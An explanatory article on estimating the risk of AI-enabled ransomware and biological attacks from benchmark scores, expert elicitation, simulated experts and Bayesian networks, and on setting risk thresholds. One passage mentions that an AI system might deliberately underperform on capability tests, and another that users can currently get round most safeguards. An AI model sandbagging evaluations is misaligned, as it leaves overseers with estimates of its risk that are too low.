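Murray and colleagues use two existing tests to estimate the effect of AI. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for an AI system to find, exploit or fix. The team picks five tasks of increasing difficulty from each test and asks experts about each one, "If this is the hardest task that an AI system can reliably do, how likely is a gang with that system to get in?" The answers link test scores to risk, so an analyst can look up the estimated risk from a new AI system's score.

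Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached took part. Each made about 50 estimates, giving for each a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop led by superforecasters and revised their answers. The process can take up to a month of part-time work per scenario.

Murray and colleagues combine the experts' answers by simulation rather than simply averaging them. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. Suppose one expert expects many gangs and a high success rate, while another expects few gangs and a low one. Because each calculation uses only one expert's values, the high figures stay together and the low figures stay together, so the results show how far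 apart the two experts are. Mixing their answers within a calculation would hide some of this disagreement.

Using human experts for all nine scenarios would have been too expensive, so the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five kinds of cybersecurity specialist for the others. They could compare the two on the ransomware scenario, where the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected AI to increase total risk by much more than the model did, in some cases more than ten times as much.

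Neither the simulated nor the human experts were fully consistent. The simulated experts sometimes estimated less risk from a more capable AI system. One human expert gave a value three times lower than the figure for a world without AI, and another gave the same answer for all five tasks. More expertise in AI or hacking wouldn't necessarily prevent these inconsistencies, but software could flag them before the final round.

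The published totals for ransomware come from the simulated experts. Five per cent of the computer's results fell below the low figure and five per cent fell above the high one.

| AI that criminals can use | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| The best available in late 2025 | $8.8 million a year | $1.75 billion a year |
| AI that can do every task in both tests | $30 million a year | $2.9 billion a year |

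The high figure for the AI of late 2025 is about 200 times the low one. The human experts would probably have produced a wider range, since the simulated experts disagreed less. These ranges describe uncertainty about the average yearly loss, and the researchers think the risk of rare, extremely damaging attacks needs separate modelling. They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet. The first row is out of date, since OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity in September 2026.

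### What a developer could do with the results

A range this wide can still settle some decisions. Suppose a safeguard would prevent a tenth of the losses from ransomware of this kind. Based on the first row of the table, the saving would be between $0.88 million and $175 million a year. If the safeguard costs $0.5 million, it is worth buying anywhere in that range. If it costs $20 million, whether it is worth buying depends on where in the range the true saving lies. A company that wants to minimise average losses could use the mean of all the computer's results, but a few very high results can raise the mean a lot.

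The breakdown into steps is probably more useful than the total loss estimate. If AI made the 50% step certain to succeed, the expected loss would double, whereas making a 90% step certain would add only 11%. The number of gangs or attempts has no such limit. A developer with limited time should therefore worry more about whether its system helps new criminals get started than about whether it helps experienced ones copy data out of a network. This would hold even if the dollar figures were far off.

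However, these risk models leave out the effect of safeguards, which is essential to deciding whether to release an AI system. They assume that criminals have full use of the system's abilities. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying by the probability that criminals get round the safeguards, but they omit this factor because determined users can currently get round most of them. A developer choosing between a restricted release and an open one would need to include that probability. The risk models also leave out improvements in defence, some of which could come from AI.

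Some of the links between tests and risks are also weak. The researchers use Cybench to estimate how AI would affect ransom negotiations, mainly because it includes tasks on encryption, though they accept that it's a poor fit.

A more dangerous problem is that the tests could understate what an AI system can do. The testers might not find the best way to use it, or the system might deliberately underperform. Either would make the estimates too low in every scenario. Murray and colleagues expect that including this possibility would affect the results more than any other factor. Capability thresholds have the same weakness because they rely on the same tests.

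When Anthropic and OpenAI restricted models because they couldn't rule out a dangerous ability, a numerical risk estimate would have been most useful for deciding how strong the safeguards should be. The developers knew that a model might have crossed a threshold, but not how far above it the model might be.

### Bayesian networks and the Berkeley proposal

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, similarly propose numerical thresholds, with the uncertainty stated, so that developers can tell when they are getting close. They reviewed the thresholds that AI companies had published for cyberattacks and found that most describe abilities, such as finding unknown software flaws without human help. Meta's instead describe outcomes, such as an automated attack on a well-protected network. They also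 object that companies' thresholds are usually not based on specific threats.

One proposal is to estimate the risk with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each box represents something uncertain and arrows show which boxes affect others. Each box contains probabilities that depend on the boxes pointing to it. For example, one box might give a 50% chance that a criminal has a good AI system. Arrows would lead from it to two other boxes, one for whether a fake email fools someone and one for whether the software attached to the email escapes detection.

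| Does the criminal have good AI? | Email fools someone | Software escapes detection | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| No | 10% | 20% | 2% |

The chance that the attack works is 7%, the average of 12% and 2%. An analyst who averaged each column and then multiplied would get 15% × 40%, or 6%, because that calculation ignores the common cause. If investigators learn that the criminal has good AI, the estimate rises from 7% to 12%. If they instead learn that the attack worked, the chance that the criminal had good AI rises from 50% to about 86%.

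These figures are invented, but they show why the method suits a fast-changing subject. Analysts can combine test results, trials by human attackers and reports of real incidents in one diagram, and update the estimate when any of them changes. But the estimate can still be wrong if the inputs are bad or the diagram omits a common cause that nobody has thought of.

SaferAI's risk models are also Bayesian networks, but fairly simple ones. Test scores affect each factor, and each step depends on the step before. This is enough to calculate the overall chance of success, but not to answer every question about how one step affects another. Jackson and colleagues model phishing instead of ransomware, including how AI affects the content, targeting and number of fake emails and the defences against them. They don't propose a definitive threshold, so someone still has to decide how much harm is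 acceptable.

Their paper also describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort money from organisations, targeting 17 of them in a month. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, a ten-person gang without AI succeeds about 13 times in a year. The comparison is rough, because stealing data is easier than stealing and encrypting it, and one exceptional criminal is weak evidence about the average. But it suggests that analysts should check whether their ranges allow for one person doing the work of a gang.

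### Using estimates to choose capability thresholds

A developer can use risk estimates without basing its decisions mainly on them. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed that a company first decide how much risk is too much. For example, it might say that its AI system must not raise the chance of a certain amount of criminal damage by more than a set number of percentage points. The company would use that limit to help choose its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions.

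Their reason is that limits on risk are better justified in principle but harder to check reliably. They would give risk estimates a more direct role if the estimates improved. They also think regulators are ultimately better placed than companies to set the limits.

Murray and colleagues describe how to derive a safeguard requirement from a general limit on harm. Suppose a regulator decides that an AI system may add at most $1 billion a year to losses from cybercrime, and allots a tenth of this, $100 million, to one ransomware scenario. If a system with a certain test score would add $400 million in that scenario without safeguards, the safeguards must prevent at least three-quarters of those losses. The company can then require safeguards of that strength for any system with this score, which is the kind of paired threshold that Campos and colleagues propose.

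The rule is only as precise as the estimate behind it. If the $400 million could be anywhere from $40 million to $4 billion, the safeguards might need to prevent none of the added losses or 97.5% of them. The middle position helps mostly because experts can argue about the estimate months before a release, when nobody yet knows which product it will delay. Before the space shuttle's launch, by contrast, engineers had one evening to argue for waiting.

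Most companies use capability thresholds to make decisions, as the last part of the proposal recommends. They seem to have done much less about the first part, since SaferAI gave them low scores for defining risk tolerance.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is similarly flexible. Companies that sign it agree to model the most serious risks and to estimate the probability and severity of harm, either in numbers or in words, such as "unlikely" for the probability and "high" for the impact. They must also set measurable levels of model capability that determine whether a risk is acceptable, and they may add risk estimates to these levels. A company can therefore follow the code without stating a numerical probability of harm or a numerical limit on it.

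### Forecasts of an attack with no precedent

Criminals attack firms often enough for analysts to check some of their estimates. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions before trials that compare attackers with and without AI. One of their risk models predicts that gangs will carry out many more attacks that combine theft and encryption once AI can do every task in BountyBench. They think the increase would be large enough for security companies to notice. Proving that AI caused it would still be hard, because AI systems and criminals' methods are both changing quickly.

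Forecasts of a biological attack are much harder to check. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, published estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, that kills more than 100,000 people.

| Situation | Median expert's estimate for a year |
|---|---|
| At the time of the survey | 0.3% |
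| AI matches a team of top virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| The same, with screening of orders for synthetic DNA and stronger AI safeguards | 0.4% |

A median says nothing about how closely the experts agreed, so these figures shouldn't be mistaken for a consensus.

Most of the experts expected AI to reach the level in the second row after 2030. Tests in 2025 suggested that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it. An expert who accepted the original answers would conclude that the higher risk had arrived years early. Another might decide that the test was easier than it had seemed, or that doing well on it was less dangerous. The experts seem to have judged the pace of AI progress poorly, but their error about timing doesn't show whether 1.5% was too high or too low.

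The experts' figures may still be good enough to justify some precautions. Reducing the yearly risk from 1.5% to 0.4% would prevent at least 1,100 deaths a year on average. If the experts overestimated the reduction tenfold, it would still prevent 110 deaths a year. At the UK Ministry of Defence's suggested £1 million for each death prevented, that would justify spending £110 million a year. The estimates are less useful for deciding whether to spend several billion pounds.

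### When nobody can check the probability

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. A forecaster can get a probability from the record of similar events, from a well-tested theory, or from personal judgement. Insurers have records of car accidents, and astronomers can calculate the path of an asteroid. Forecasters have no comparable record or tested theory for human extinction caused by AI, so they have to rely on judgement. Someone who has predicted elections or wars well may still be unable to tell a 1% risk of extinction from a 0.01% risk, because forecasters get almost no practice with such small probabilities.

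This is a strong objection to treating those estimates as measurements. It is much weaker for ransomware, where analysts can count attacks and run trials of individual steps. Biological attacks are somewhere in between. Researchers can test whether AI helps a beginner with laboratory work, but not how many people would use that help to start an epidemic, or how far the disease would spread. A risk estimate that multiplies a well-tested probability by guesses about those two unknowns is still mostly guesswork.

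SaferAI replies that numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. Two people who both call a biological attack "unlikely" may not notice that one expects ten would-be attackers and the other a thousand. If they write down their numbers, they can see what to investigate. This helps with questions that evidence can answer, but two people could find the exact source of their disagreement about extinction and still have no way to resolve it.

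Another reply is that governments can't avoid judging the risk, because even doing nothing implies a view of how likely the harm is. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that governments should choose policies that would help across a wide range of estimates. This works well for cheap measures with other benefits, such as better computer security or screening DNA orders. It doesn't settle whether to halt AI development for a year, which would be very expensive and could be well worth it if the risk is 5%, but not if it is tiny. A government facing that choice needs at least a rough view of the probability, even though it may have no way to check it.
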